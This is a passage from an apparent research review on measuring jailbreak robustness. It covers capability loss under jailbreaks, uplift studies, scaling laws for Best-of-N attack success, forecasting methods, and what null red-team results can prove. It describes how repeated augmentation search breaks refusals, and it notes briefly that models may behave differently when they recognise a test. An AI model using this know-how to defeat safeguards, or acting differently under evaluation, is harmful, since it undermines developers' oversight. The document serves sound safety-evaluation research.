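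Jailbreaks appear to reduce stronger models' performance less. Zhu and colleagues ran their 28 jailbreaks on five sets of biology and other science questions. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, lost 33.1% of its normal performance on average, and Claude Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% with maximum reasoning. Many of these jailbreaks hide the request in a code, and the larger models were better at reading it. Boundary Point Jailbreaking reduced Opus 4.6's performance by only 2%.

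Jailbreaks reduced performance more on multiple-choice questions that required reasoning than on those that mainly required recall. Across the models, the average loss was 21.8% on the questions that needed the most reasoning and 12.0% on those that needed the least. For each jailbreak, the researchers reported the best result from ten ways of asking, which is what a determined attacker might use. In a preliminary test on a longer task, a version of Opus 4.6 working as an agent showed an average loss of 40%. An attacker can therefore expect a jailbroken model to recall facts nearly as well as the original, but it may be much less capable of carrying out a long project. Zhu and colleagues recommend that developers' safety arguments not rely on jailbreaks making a model much less capable.

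Augmentation search might reduce the quality of a model's answers only slightly. Zhu and colleagues found larger losses with jailbreaks that added more text to the request, and random changes to spelling or capitals add very little. But scrambled words could cause a model to misinterpret the question. An attacker who gets a poor answer can keep sampling for a better one, if they can recognise it.

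### What the answer adds

An accurate answer may still give the attacker only information they could have found elsewhere. Souly and colleagues chose requests that someone with internet access could answer well within an hour. This makes the answers easy to check and safe to publish, but a jailbreak on their benchmark saves an attacker about an hour of searching. Anthropic made a similar argument about Fable 5 when it said that weaker models could find the same software vulnerabilities.

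Researchers call the added ability "uplift" and measure it by comparing how people perform a task with and without a model. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based tasks as novices with only the internet. The pilot study *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) made a similar comparison among people with no laboratory experience who had to carry out a procedure at the bench.

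An existing model can serve as the baseline, as well as the internet. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which novices had five hours to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus, using either the new Beam model or Kimi K3, an existing one. The developers wanted to know what releasing Beam would add when Kimi K3 was already available. They found no statistically significant difference and concluded that neither model gives novices material help. A small comparison between two models is weak evidence for such a broad conclusion.

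Results elsewhere are mixed. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists earlier trials, including a 2024 OpenAI study of 100 people that found mild uplift at most, an Anthropic laboratory trial with eight people that found none, and a later trial with an uplift ratio of 2.53 for Claude Opus 4. The models, tasks and baselines all differ, so researchers can't take a single figure from these trials and apply it to the answers an augmentation search has found.

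Some harms do not depend on uplift. A threatening letter harms the neighbour who receives it whether or not the sender could have written it without the model. When a harm does depend on uplift and the model's answer provides none, the safeguard has still failed, and the same failure would be more serious in a more capable model.

### When one success is enough

One verified jailbreak refutes a developer's claim that a system cannot give a certain kind of help, whether it took one attempt or 10,000. These objections therefore don't justify dismissing an isolated jailbreak as a fluke. It doesn't refute a claim that such failures are rare, because one success in 10,000 attempts is consistent with a claim that fewer than one in 1,000 succeeds.

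A model that answers a harmful request only once in 10,000 attempts may still do so too often. If that one answer contains what the attacker needs, they can copy it and share it with people who have never used the model, even if the developer later blocks the prompt.

Some plans require more than one answer from the model. If an attacker needs eight answers and has an independent 50% chance of getting each one within their budget, they will get all eight only about 0.4% of the time. But an attacker who already knows seven of the eight steps needs only one answer, and the developer usually can't tell which step is missing.

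## Predicting success at larger budgets

Testers usually have a smaller budget than a determined attacker, so they have to extrapolate the attacker's success rate from their own attempts. The estimate depends on how vulnerability varies from one request to another.

### What a one-attempt score leaves out

Suppose a test uses $K$ harmful requests, and each attempt at request $i$ succeeds with probability $p_i$. If the attempts are independent,

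$$\mathrm{ASR@}N = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left[1-(1-p_i)^N\right]$$

The probability $p_i$ depends on the attack, the target system and the judge together, so changing any of them can change it.

With one attempt per request, the formula gives the average of the $p_i$. Two systems can have the same average but very different success rates after repeated attempts. For example, every attempt on the first system might have a 1% chance of success, while on the second, one request in a hundred always succeeds and the others never do. Both have an ASR@1 of 1%. After 1,000 attempts per request, the first has an ASR of nearly 100% and the second is still at 1%.

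Zhang and colleagues found a milder version of this when they compared two defences on Gemma 2 9B, a small open-weight model. One defence, SAGE, prompts the model to assess each request before answering, and it stopped 99.8% of individual attempts. The other, a separate classifier, stopped 95.6%. But when the researchers tried each of 100 requests 100 times, SAGE let through harmful answers to 12 requests and the classifier to 10. Of the 10,000 attempts, the roughly 20 that got past SAGE were spread over more requests than the roughly 440 that got past the classifier. The researchers attribute SAGE's weakness to the fact that the model samples its safety verdict along with the answer, so an attacker who asks again also gets a new verdict.

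Ranking attacks by their one-attempt scores can also give the wrong order for larger budgets. Feng and colleagues compared text augmentation with ADV-LLM, which uses a trained model to write extra text to add to the request. Against GPT-4.1-mini, augmentation did worse on the first attempt but had overtaken ADV-LLM by the fifteenth. After 1,000 attempts, it had succeeded on 93% of the requests, compared with 75% for ADV-LLM. In tests by Nguyen and colleagues, one attack led another by 32 percentage points but trailed it by 50 after both were limited to five responses per request. However, they had also changed how the first attack searched.

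The attacker's budget matters for current models too. Gemini 4 Argon, the most robust model in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker had 150 queries and 66% at the largest budget tested. These attackers learn from the model's replies, so the formulas in the rest of this section, which assume independent attempts, don't apply to them.

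### Beyond the measured budget

A tester who has made $M$ attempts at every request can calculate ASR@N for any $N$ up to $M$. If a request succeeded $k$ times, the chance that a random batch of $N$ attempts contains at least one success is

$$1-\binom{M-k}{N}\Big/\binom{M}{N}$$

and the average over all requests estimates the ASR. For larger $N$ the formula is no use, because a batch can't contain more attempts than the tester made.

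Simply estimating each $p_i$ as $k/M$ and putting it into the formula for ASR@N badly underestimates success on hard requests. Suppose a request succeeds once in 500 attempts on average. A tester who tries it 100 times has an 82% chance of seeing no success, and would then estimate $p_i$ as zero and predict that the request will never succeed. For a large group of such requests, this method would forecast an ASR@1,000 of about 18%, when the actual figure would be about 86%.

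### The Best-of-N formula

Hughes and colleagues avoided estimating each request separately and fitted a curve to the average. They found that their results roughly followed

$$-\log(\mathrm{ASR}) = aN^{-b}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants that they estimated from the data. On a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes, the left-hand side falls along a straight line as $N$ grows. The constant $b$ gives the steepness of the line, and a larger $b$ means that the ASR approaches 100% sooner. The steepness was similar for many of the models, but the height of the line varied considerably.

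To test its forecasts, the formula was fitted to the first 1,000 attempts and extended to the full budget. The forecasts were off by 4.6 percentage points on average (4.4 for text, 6.3 for images and 2.5 for audio). They were accurate for some models with a lower final attack success rate, such as Gemini Pro, but consistently too low for models with a high one. Underestimates are the worse error in a safety forecast because they make a system look more robust than it is.

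The published results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 41% at 100 attempts and 78% at 10,000, show how the formula behaves. This is an illustration from two points, whereas the researchers fitted their curves to many. The left-hand side is $-\log(0.41)=0.892$ at the smaller budget and $-\log(0.78)=0.248$ at the larger one, so

$$b=\frac{\log(0.892/0.248)}{\log(10{,}000/100)}\approx 0.28$$

Each tenfold increase in attempts multiplies $-\log(\mathrm{ASR})$ by $10^{-0.28}$, or about 0.53. The curve therefore gives an ASR of about 62% at 1,000 attempts, which lies between two measurements, and about 88% at 100,000, which is more attempts than the researchers tried.

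Hughes and colleagues say the trend suggests the search may eventually break any request, but that this needs confirming at much larger budgets. The formula can't confirm it, because the ASR it predicts approaches 100% as $N$ grows for any positive $a$ and $b$. If a tenth of the requests were impossible to break, the true ASR would level off at 90%, and the early part of the curve might look much the same.

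### Why the average follows a power law

In a power law, one quantity varies as a fixed power of another, as in the $N^{-b}$ above. For a single request, the chance that all $N$ attempts fail is $(1-p)^N$, which shrinks exponentially with $N$, so the power law must come from averaging over requests with very different values of $p$.

The Beta distribution is a convenient way to describe such a spread. It covers probabilities from 0 to 1, and its two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, control its shape: the density at $p$ is proportional to $p^{\alpha-1}(1-p)^{\beta-1}$. To find the share of requests still unbroken after $N$ attempts, average $(1-p)^N$ over this distribution:

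$$1-\mathrm{ASR@}N=\frac{\int_0^1 p^{\alpha-1}(1-p)^{\beta+N-1}\,dp}{\int_0^1 p^{\alpha-1}(1-p)^{\beta-1}\,dp}=\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\cdot\frac{\Gamma(\beta+N)}{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta+N)}$$

Here $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole. For large $N$, the last fraction is approximately $N^{-\alpha}$, so

$$1-\mathrm{ASR@}N\approx\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,N^{-\alpha}$$

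When the ASR is close to 100%, $-\log(\mathrm{ASR})$ is nearly equal to $1-\mathrm{ASR}$, so this becomes the Best-of-N formula with $\alpha$ in place of $b$.

The table compares a Beta distribution with $\alpha=0.3$ and $\beta=30$ to a set of identical requests. The average success rate per attempt is about 1% in both.

| Attempts per request | ASR if $p$ varies (Beta) | ASR if every $p$ is 1% |
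|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 100 | 36% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 66% | over 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 83% | nearly 100% |

In the varied set, about a fifth of the requests succeed less than once in 10,000 attempts, and about 5% succeed less than once in a million. The search breaks the easy requests early, and the ones left over are increasingly hard, so each further tenfold increase in the budget achieves less. A smaller $\alpha$ means more of these very hard requests and a slower rise in the ASR. (Feng and colleagues say at one point that risk grows rapidly when $\alpha$ is small, but their own formula implies the opposite.)

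Before the Best-of-N results appeared, *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) had derived a power law for models making repeated attempts at difficult tasks, using a Beta distribution. Schaeffer and colleagues then proved that the distribution doesn't have to be Beta. Under mild conditions, the average follows a power law with exponent $b$ if and only if the density of $p$ near zero behaves like $p^{b-1}$. At large $N$, the average therefore depends mainly on how many requests are nearly unbreakable.

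Their result also explains why Llama 3 8B was an exception in the Best-of-N data, with an ASR that rose faster than any power law. The search found a successful attack for every request within its budget, so the test set had no group of very hard requests to slow the rise.

### Forecasting from the spread of requests

If the spread of $p$ determines the curve, a tester can estimate the spread and calculate the curve from it. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, argue that this works better than fitting a line to the average success rates. The rates at 10, 50 and 100 attempts all come from the same record, and some are noisier than others, but ordinary regression treats them as independent and equally reliable. The slope measured at small budgets can also be wrong for larger ones, if moderately hard requests dominate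 the curve at first and a few much harder ones dominate it later.

In their tests, the regression sometimes predicted success rates above 100%. They describe it as a line relating the logarithm of the success rate to the logarithm of the number of attempts, and a rising line of this kind eventually passes 100%. The Best-of-N formula in the form given above can't predict rates above 100%, but it has the other weaknesses.

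Kazdan and colleagues fit a Beta distribution directly to the number of successes and attempts for each request. A request with no successes in 100 attempts then counts as evidence that $p$ is small, without forcing the estimate to zero. They also make more attempts at the requests with the fewest successes. Knowing whether an easy request succeeds 25% or 75% of the time adds almost nothing to a forecast, since it will succeed within a few attempts in both cases. On mathematics, programming and jailbreaking data, their forecasts for up to 1,000 attempts were closer to the measured rates than those of earlier methods.

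Feng and colleagues developed a similar method, SABER, in January 2026, and released it as a software package. It first estimates $\alpha$ from a small number of attempts, $n$, at each request. It then extends the curve from the success rate measured at that budget:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{ASR@}N}=1-(1-\mathrm{ASR@}n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\hat\alpha}$$

The hats mark estimates. Because the forecast starts from a measured success rate, it doesn't need $\beta$ and depends less on the distribution being exactly Beta.

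The researchers tested SABER on 159 HarmBench requests, with three attacks, two models (Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1-mini) and two judges. From 100 attempts per request, it predicted the ASR at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. The shortcut of using $k/M$ for each request had an average error of 12.04 points.

The average somewhat overstates SABER's accuracy, because in several of the twelve combinations the ASR at 1,000 attempts was already above 98%, which left little room for error. In the four combinations that used random text augmentation, the errors averaged 2.8 points for SABER and 19 for the shortcut. SABER's largest error was 6 points, when it forecast 82.5% and the measured rate was 88.6%. Its forecasts were too low in nine of the twelve combinations, and the Best-of-N formula also tends to forecast too low.

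SABER can also estimate how many attempts an attacker would need to reach a given ASR. Using 200 attempts per request, the researchers estimated the budget for a 95% ASR in three cases. They predicted 466, 382 and 197 attempts, and measured 484, 320 and 223. An error of a few percentage points in the ASR can correspond to a much larger error in the budget, because the ASR rises very slowly with additional attempts near 95%.

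### Is it really a power law?

Two papers from 2026 dispute the shape of the curve at large budgets. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, report that it can change from a power law to exponential growth. They sampled repeated answers from Llama and OLMo models, with and without added text that an optimisation program had designed to defeat the model's refusals. Without the added text, the share of unbroken requests fell as a power law. With it, the share fell faster and fitted

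$$1-\mathrm{ASR@}N\approx C\,N^{-\nu}e^{-\mu N}$$

where $C$, $\nu$ and $\mu$ are constants. The extra factor $e^{-\mu N}$ appears if even the hardest request has some minimum chance of success on every attempt. Suppose that minimum is one in 1,000. After 100 attempts, the factor is about 0.90 and hard to notice. After 10,000, it is about 0.00005, and almost nothing remains unbroken. A forecast from the smaller budget would miss the change completely.

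Halder and colleagues found the crossover on weaker models, including Llama 3.2 3B. The power law persisted under attack on a stronger model, which they call GPT-Turbo-4.5. They attribute the difference to how strong the attack is relative to the model's safety training.

*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, September 2026) contradicts both descriptions. It reports that the curve is never a clean power law and that the exponential part comes from testing too few requests.

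Biroli borrows a model from the physics of glass, in which particles are trapped and escape by crossing energy barriers. Here, a refusal is the trap. Each request has its own basic barrier $s$, and each augmentation adds a random barrier $h$. The chance of a harmful answer is

$$p=e^{-(s+h/T)}$$

where $T$ is the sampling temperature. Five numbers describe how the barriers vary across requests and augmentations. If the attacker samples one answer per augmentation, only each request's average success rate matters, and under this model the averages follow approximately a log-normal distribution, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve. A log-normal distribution has fewer extremely hard requests than a Beta distribution does. The exponent therefore isn't constant, and grows slowly with the number of attempts.

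Biroli tested this on open-weight models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, using up to 400 harmful requests. Most experiments added random noise to the model's internal representation of the input, which requires access to the model, but random character changes showed the same structure. In the main test, the measured exponent rose from 0.1 at two attempts to more than 2 at between 100 and 1,000 attempts, with no sign of leveling off.

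The curve then turned exponential. Biroli attributes this to the hardest request in the set. Once the search has broken almost all the others, the average depends on that one request, and the curve for a single request is always exponential. When Biroli repeated the calculation on random subsets of the requests, the turn came at larger budgets for larger subsets, which would not be expected if it reflected a property of the model itself.

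Biroli also used 100 augmentations per request to forecast the share of requests still unbroken at up to 10,000 attempts. On two Qwen models, the barrier model's forecasts were accurate to within a factor of about 1.2, while Feng and colleagues' Beta distribution was off by factors of about 1.7 and 2. The barrier model was still more accurate with other judges, and a plain power law was off by factors of 1.4 to 20. The judges were unreliable (in an audit, people agreed with only 14% of the main judge's flags), so the results support the shape of the curve more than the success rates.

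The two papers conflict less than they seem to, because they studied different attacks. Biroli's explanation could also account for what Halder and colleagues saw. Optimised text makes every request easier to break, so on a weak model even the hardest request may be broken within the test's budget, and the exponential part of the curve would show. On a strong model, the hardest request may not be broken within the budget, and the curve would still look like a power law. A judge that wrongly flags a small share of responses to every request would create a similar minimum success rate. Repeating the optimised attacks with many more requests would help separate these explanations, since a crossover that is a property of the model should not move.

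A changing exponent would explain why earlier forecasts were often too low. If the exponent keeps growing, a line fitted to small budgets is too shallow, and the true ASR rises above it. Hughes and colleagues noticed a slight bend of this kind in the GPT-4o data.

The choice of curve matters little for short forecasts. The next table, again an illustration, puts three curves through the same two Claude 3.5 Sonnet results, 41% at 100 attempts and 78% at 10,000.

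| Curve | 1,000 attempts | 100,000 attempts | 1,000,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N formula | 62% | 88% | 93% |
| Beta distribution | 64% | 87% | 92% |
| Log-normal distribution | 61% | 90% | 96% |

At ten times the largest measured budget, the curves differ by at most about three percentage points. At a hundred times, the Beta curve predicts that 8% of requests remain unbroken, and the log-normal curve predicts 4%. The gap would be wider if some requests were impossible to break, or if all of them had a minimum success rate. *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* adds another candidate, a saturating exponential, which rises quickly and then levels off as the attacker's computing resources, rather than the number of attempts, increase.

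None of the forecasts by Hughes, Kazdan, Feng or Biroli was checked beyond 10,000 attempts per request. Kazdan and colleagues point out that their data can't resolve success rates below about one in 10,000, and that frontier companies would need to predict several orders of magnitude further. Forecasts for ten times the measured budget have reasonable support, but a forecast for a million attempts from a test of 1,000 depends mostly on the choice of curve.

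### More users instead of more attempts

A developer may be less concerned about one attacker who repeats a request than about millions of users who each ask something different. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) addresses the second case. It tries to predict how dangerous the worst query in a large deployment would be from a much smaller sample of queries.

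Researchers used a model to generate up to 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each query, they measured the probability that a Claude model would produce a harmful output. In most experiments, this was the probability of one specific answer or keyword, which takes much less compute to calculate than sampling and grading thousands of responses. They then took the ten highest probabilities in a small sample of queries, fitted a line to them on a transformed scale, and extended the line to a larger number of queries.

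Forecasts of the worst of 90,000 queries, based on a sample of 900, were within a factor of ten of the true probability in 86% of the misuse cases. That margin is wide, so a forecast of one in 1,000 could mean a true probability of one in 100. But developers can use the method to anticipate a failure that never occurred in the sample. In tests of worst-query risk, it underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a log-normal distribution.

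That doesn't contradict Biroli's success with a log-normal distribution, because ASR at a large $N$ depends on the requests that are hardest to break, while the forecast of the worst query in a deployment depends on the easiest.

The total risk can also be high when no single query is especially dangerous. If each of 100,000 queries has a one-in-50,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one is 86%.

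*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) efficiently estimates such small probabilities for a sample of queries and uses the results to forecast the worst case among unseen ones. The arithmetic is the same as for repeated attempts. If one query in 1,000 exceeds some risk threshold, a deployment of 5,000 queries has a 99% chance of including at least one such query. The paper tested its forecasts on 309 queries with 25 paraphrases of each, using 30% of them to predict the risk in the rest.

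In both studies, the test queries and the later queries came from the same source. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when users start asking for different things, or when attackers change their queries in response to the model.

### What a forecast covers

An ASR forecast applies to the requests in the test, or to others like them. Feng and colleagues warn that their fitted values describe one set of requests under one attack, model and judge, and that the forecast may change if the requests do. SABER remained fairly accurate when they fitted it to only some of the 159 requests, with an average error of 2.1 points from 80 requests and 2.9 from 40. But these smaller sets came from the same benchmark. Requests from another source could include a different share of very hard ones, and that share determines the forecast at large budgets.

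The forecast also covers only the attack that the tester used. In SABER's tests on GPT-4.1-mini, 1,000 attempts succeeded on 75%, 93% or nearly 100% of the requests, depending on the attack, even with the same judge. A forecast ASR of 20% for random spelling changes therefore doesn't show how often a better attack would succeed. If the developer retrains the model or adds a classifier, the old measurements no longer describe the system.

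Finally, the formulas assume that $p$ stays the same across attempts. If the developer bans accounts or limits requests, a real attacker may never reach the forecast budget, and the forecast will be too high. An attacker who learns from each refusal can raise $p$ over time, which would make the forecast too low.

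## What a search that finds nothing shows

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra wrote in *Notes on Structured Programming* that testing can show that a program has bugs but never that it has none. His example was a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit numbers. There are $2^{54}$ possible pairs of inputs, and testing them all at tens of microseconds each would have taken more than 10,000 years. A tester can check only a tiny sample and may miss whole classes of critical cases. Dijkstra concluded that engineers had to reason about the circuit's structure instead of treating it as a black box.

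Nobody can yet prove by examining a large language model's internals that it will refuse a request, so testers have to sample prompts. If none of the sampled prompts work, the methods for forecasting results at larger budgets have no successes to fit a curve to. The null result still puts an upper limit on how often prompts of the tested kind work, though it can't show that no prompt works.

### The rule of three

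Suppose a tester makes $n$ independent attempts, each with the same chance $p$ of a harmful answer, and gets none. The probability of that outcome is $(1-p)^n$, which shrinks as $p$ grows. The tester looks for the value of $p$ at which the outcome would have had only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three, and usually credit a 1983 medical paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who reported no deaths or complications from keyhole operations. A surgeon with no deaths in 100 operations can rule out only death rates above about 3%. The approximation is good for $n$ above 30.

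AdvBench is a widely used set of 520 harmful requests. If a system refuses all of them, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is 0.57%, or about one in 174.

The 95% means that if the true rate were 0.57%, 95% of such tests would have found at least one failure. The chance that the true rate is below 0.57% may not be 95%, because it also depends on what the tester had reason to believe beforehand.

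The bound is also a pessimistic limit, not a best estimate, and *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining several bounds compounds the pessimism. Suppose a system refuses 520 requests in each of ten categories, and someone wants an upper bound on the chance that an attacker who tries one request from each category gets an answer. Adding the ten bounds gives 5.7%, while treating all 5,200 refusals as one test gives 0.57%.

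### What the bound means for an attacker

If an attacker makes $M$ attempts of the same kind after the tester has made $N$ without success, the highest rate within the bound gives the attacker a success chance of

$$1-(1-p)^M = 1-0.05^{M/N}$$

That is a worst case. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) calculated what an observer with no prior knowledge of a program's failure rate should expect after it has run for $t_0$ hours without failing. Under one mathematical version of complete ignorance, the chance that it will run for another $t$ hours without failing is $t_0/(t_0+t)$, so the observer should give even odds that it will last another $t_0$ hours. The table applies both calculations to an attacker, with attempts in place of hours.

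| Attacker's attempts, after $N$ failed test attempts | Success chance at the 95% bound | Success chance expected from ignorance |
|---|---|---|
| $N/100$ | 3% | 1% |
| $N/10$ | 26% | 9% |
| $N$ | 95% | 50% |
| $10N$ | nearly 100% | 91% |

A search that finds nothing is reassuring mainly about attackers who make far fewer attempts than the tester did. For example, a tester needs a million attempts without a success to keep the worst-case chance of success at 3% for an attacker who makes 10,000 attempts.

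How the tester spreads those attempts also matters. Suppose 1,000 attempts at each of 100 requests all fail. Pooling the 100,000 attempts bounds the average success rate at 0.003%, but an attacker who wants one particular answer will put every attempt into that request. The bound for any single request is 0.3%, because the tester made only 1,000 attempts at it. A tester who sends each AdvBench request only once learns even less about any one of them. A request that would succeed 95% of the time still has a 5% chance of failing on that single attempt and being missed.

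The upper bound on the attack success rate assumes that attackers draw inputs the same way the test did, but real attackers choose their inputs. If one input in a million works, a test of 10,000 random inputs has about a 1% chance of finding it, while an attacker who already has that input succeeds every time. The bound also doesn't cover kinds of attack that the test didn't include.

Kaur (2026) points out in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a null result on one distribution of inputs sets no limit on failures under another, unless there is some reason to connect the two. Kaur compared requests from two benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 questions from real chatbot users. The benchmark requests were more than three times as similar to one another as to the users' questions. This is unsurprising for a set of attacks, and it doesn't show how closely the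 benchmarks resemble real attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of attack traffic that would show this.

### What engineers learned from very reliable software

Engineers met the same limits when computers began to control aircraft. A common requirement for airliners was less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini considered this reasonable, since even at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have roughly a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. But an observer with no prior knowledge of the system would need to see a billion hours without failure before giving even odds that the next billion would also pass without one.

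In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) calculated how long testers would wait to see one failure in a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. The expected wait is over a million years with one copy running and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

Language models are easier to test in one respect, because testers don't have to send prompts at the speed of real users. Butler and Finelli found that accelerated testing could work for a system that receives inputs very rarely. If it received one input a month and each test took a tenth of a second, the expected testing time fell to 16 days. They added that testers must also check whether each output is correct, which often takes longer than producing it. In augmentation search, the judge checks the outputs, and it must do so reliably for every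 attempt, even if there are a million.

Littlewood and Strigini explained why testers can rarely shorten a software test by making it harsher, as engineers sometimes can with other systems. A bridge that holds twice its normal load will probably hold the normal one, but software fails on specific, unobvious combinations of inputs and usually has no single stress that a tester can increase. Random augmentations have the same problem, since a system that refuses a badly scrambled request may still answer a lightly scrambled one.

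They also asked whether other evidence could fill the gap, such as a developer's record with earlier products. If a development method has succeeded $n$ times out of $n$, someone who started from ignorance should expect the next attempt to succeed with probability $(n+1)/(n+2)$. After five successes that is 86%, well short of the confidence an airliner needs. Combining a good record with a long failure-free test helps only modestly. In one of their examples, a tester who can run a program for only 1,000 hours but wants a median time to failure of a million hours essentially has to believe in that figure before the test begins.

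According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing at its most demanding safety level, but acknowledges that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

### How much a null result should change someone's mind

Kaur works with the change in belief that a result justifies. The calculation compares two hypotheses. Under the first, the system has an elevated harm rate $p_u$. Under the second, it has an acceptable rate, which Kaur usually sets at half of $p_u$. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observed result under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second. For a null result on $n$ independent prompts, it is

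$$\Lambda_0=\left(\frac{1-p_u}{1-p_u/2}\right)^n$$

The new odds that the system has the elevated rate are the prior odds multiplied by $\Lambda_0$. Suppose the odds start even and the system refuses all 520 AdvBench prompts. If the elevated rate is one in 100, $\Lambda_0$ is 0.073, and the probability that the system has that rate falls from 50% to about 7%. If the elevated rate is one in 1,000, $\Lambda_0$ is 0.77, and the probability falls only to 44%. Finding no harm is weaker evidence when the harm is rarer, because even a system with the elevated rate would then usually pass.

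Kaur uses the term "evidential ceiling" for the largest change that one result can produce within a fixed testing budget. A null result reaches the ceiling for changes towards safety, since no outcome is better than zero failures. Rescoring or reformatting the same results can't raise the ceiling. The next table gives Kaur's figures for how many prompts, all answered harmlessly, a tester needs to reach several levels of evidence.

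| Evidence wanted | Elevated rate 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds of elevated risk fall by half | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| A system at that rate passes less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Odds fall tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Odds fall a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The second row applies the rule of three in reverse. Kaur examined eight widely used test sets, the largest with 2,100 prompts. Nearly all of them are big enough to rule out a failure rate of one in 100, but a system that fails once in 10,000 prompts would pass the largest 81% of the time. If a tester runs 100,000 independent prompts, finding no failures cuts the odds of a harm rarer than about one in 72,000 by less than half.

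A tester could instead count milder failures, such as partial answers, which happen more often than complete ones. A null result would then be stronger evidence, but about partial answers. To conclude more about complete answers, the tester would need to know how much rarer they are than partial ones.

The harm rates in the table are assumptions. Kaur says published estimates for leading models are sparse, calls the chosen rates "defensible rather than authoritative", and doesn't claim that any particular biological or chemical harm is as rare as one in 100,000. Kaur works at the research arm of APIsec, a security company that might gain if developers bought more outside testing, but the formulas are simple and anyone can check them.

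### When no failures outweigh one failure

Kaur measures evidence in bits, where one bit doubles or halves the odds. With 520 prompts, a null result and a test that finds exactly one failure provide equally strong evidence when the elevated rate is about one in 750. At one in 500, the null result provides 0.75 bits for the safer hypothesis, and the single failure provides 0.25 bits for the more dangerous one. At one in 1,000, the null result provides 0.375 bits and the failure 0.625. At one in 100,000, the null result provides almost no evidence and the failure nearly one bit.

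Kaur's most prominent example uses a failure rate of one in 100, at which finding no failures provides 1.4 times as much evidence as finding one. This is easy to misread because both results favour the safer hypothesis at that rate, as Kaur explains later in the paper. In 520 prompts, a system with a 1% failure rate would fail about five times and one with half that rate would fail two or three times, so a single failure is fewer than either hypothesis predicts. The example therefore shows only that zero failures are stronger evidence of safety than one.

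A single failure provides at most one bit of evidence for the dangerous hypothesis in these comparisons, because one system fails only twice as often as the other. If the question is instead whether the system can produce the harmful output at all, a reproduced failure nearly settles it, but a null result provides almost no evidence when the failure is rare.

### Checking that the test can find a flaw

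The same reasoning applies to any kind of red-teaming, including attacks that adapt to the target. Let $q_1$ be the chance that a test finds harm in an unsafe system, and $q_0$ the chance that it does so in an acceptable one. The evidence from one null result, in bits, is

$$\kappa=\left|\log_2\frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}\right|$$

Suppose a team of attackers finds a harmful answer in 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of acceptable ones. Then 10% of unsafe systems and 90% of acceptable ones would pass. A pass is therefore nine times as likely for an acceptable system as for an unsafe one, which amounts to 3.17 bits of evidence for safety. By Kaur's calculation, a fixed list would need about 4,400 prompts to provide as much evidence about a rate of one in 1,000. But if the attackers succeed against 90% of both kinds of system, a pass provides no evidence, because it is equally likely for either kind.

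An ASR measured on vulnerable models gives only $q_1$, so it can't distinguish these two cases. The formula depends on the ratio between the chances of passing, although Kaur attributes the difference to the gap between the rates. If a test breaks 99% of unsafe systems and 90% of acceptable ones, the gap is only nine points, but a pass provides 3.3 bits because acceptable systems are ten times as likely to pass.

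To estimate $q_1$, testers need positive controls, which are systems known to have the flaw. For an augmentation search, a control might be an earlier version of the model that others have already broken, or the current version with one safeguard switched off. If the search also fails on the control, its failure on the target is little evidence that the target lacks the flaw, because the fault may lie in the judge or in the program that sends the prompts. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such controls but that almost none report how often their tests succeed against them.

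The controls need to have flaws similar to the one in question. A model with no refusal training will fail on the first attempt, which doesn't show that the search could find a weakness that appears once in 5,000 attempts. The $q_1$ measured on the control would also be too high for a model that recognises tests and behaves differently in them.

Testers also need a fair number of controls. If a search breaks all 20 of its controls, it could still miss up to 14% of such systems, according to the exact version of the rule of three. Even if the search never succeeded against an acceptable system, testers could rely on a null result to reduce the odds of danger only about sevenfold.

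The other rate, $q_0$, is harder to measure because testers would need systems they know are acceptable. False alarms from the judge and attacks that draw out trivial failures both raise it. Kaur recommends using an upper limit when testers can't estimate $q_0$, which gives a cautious figure for the evidence.

### Counting the trials

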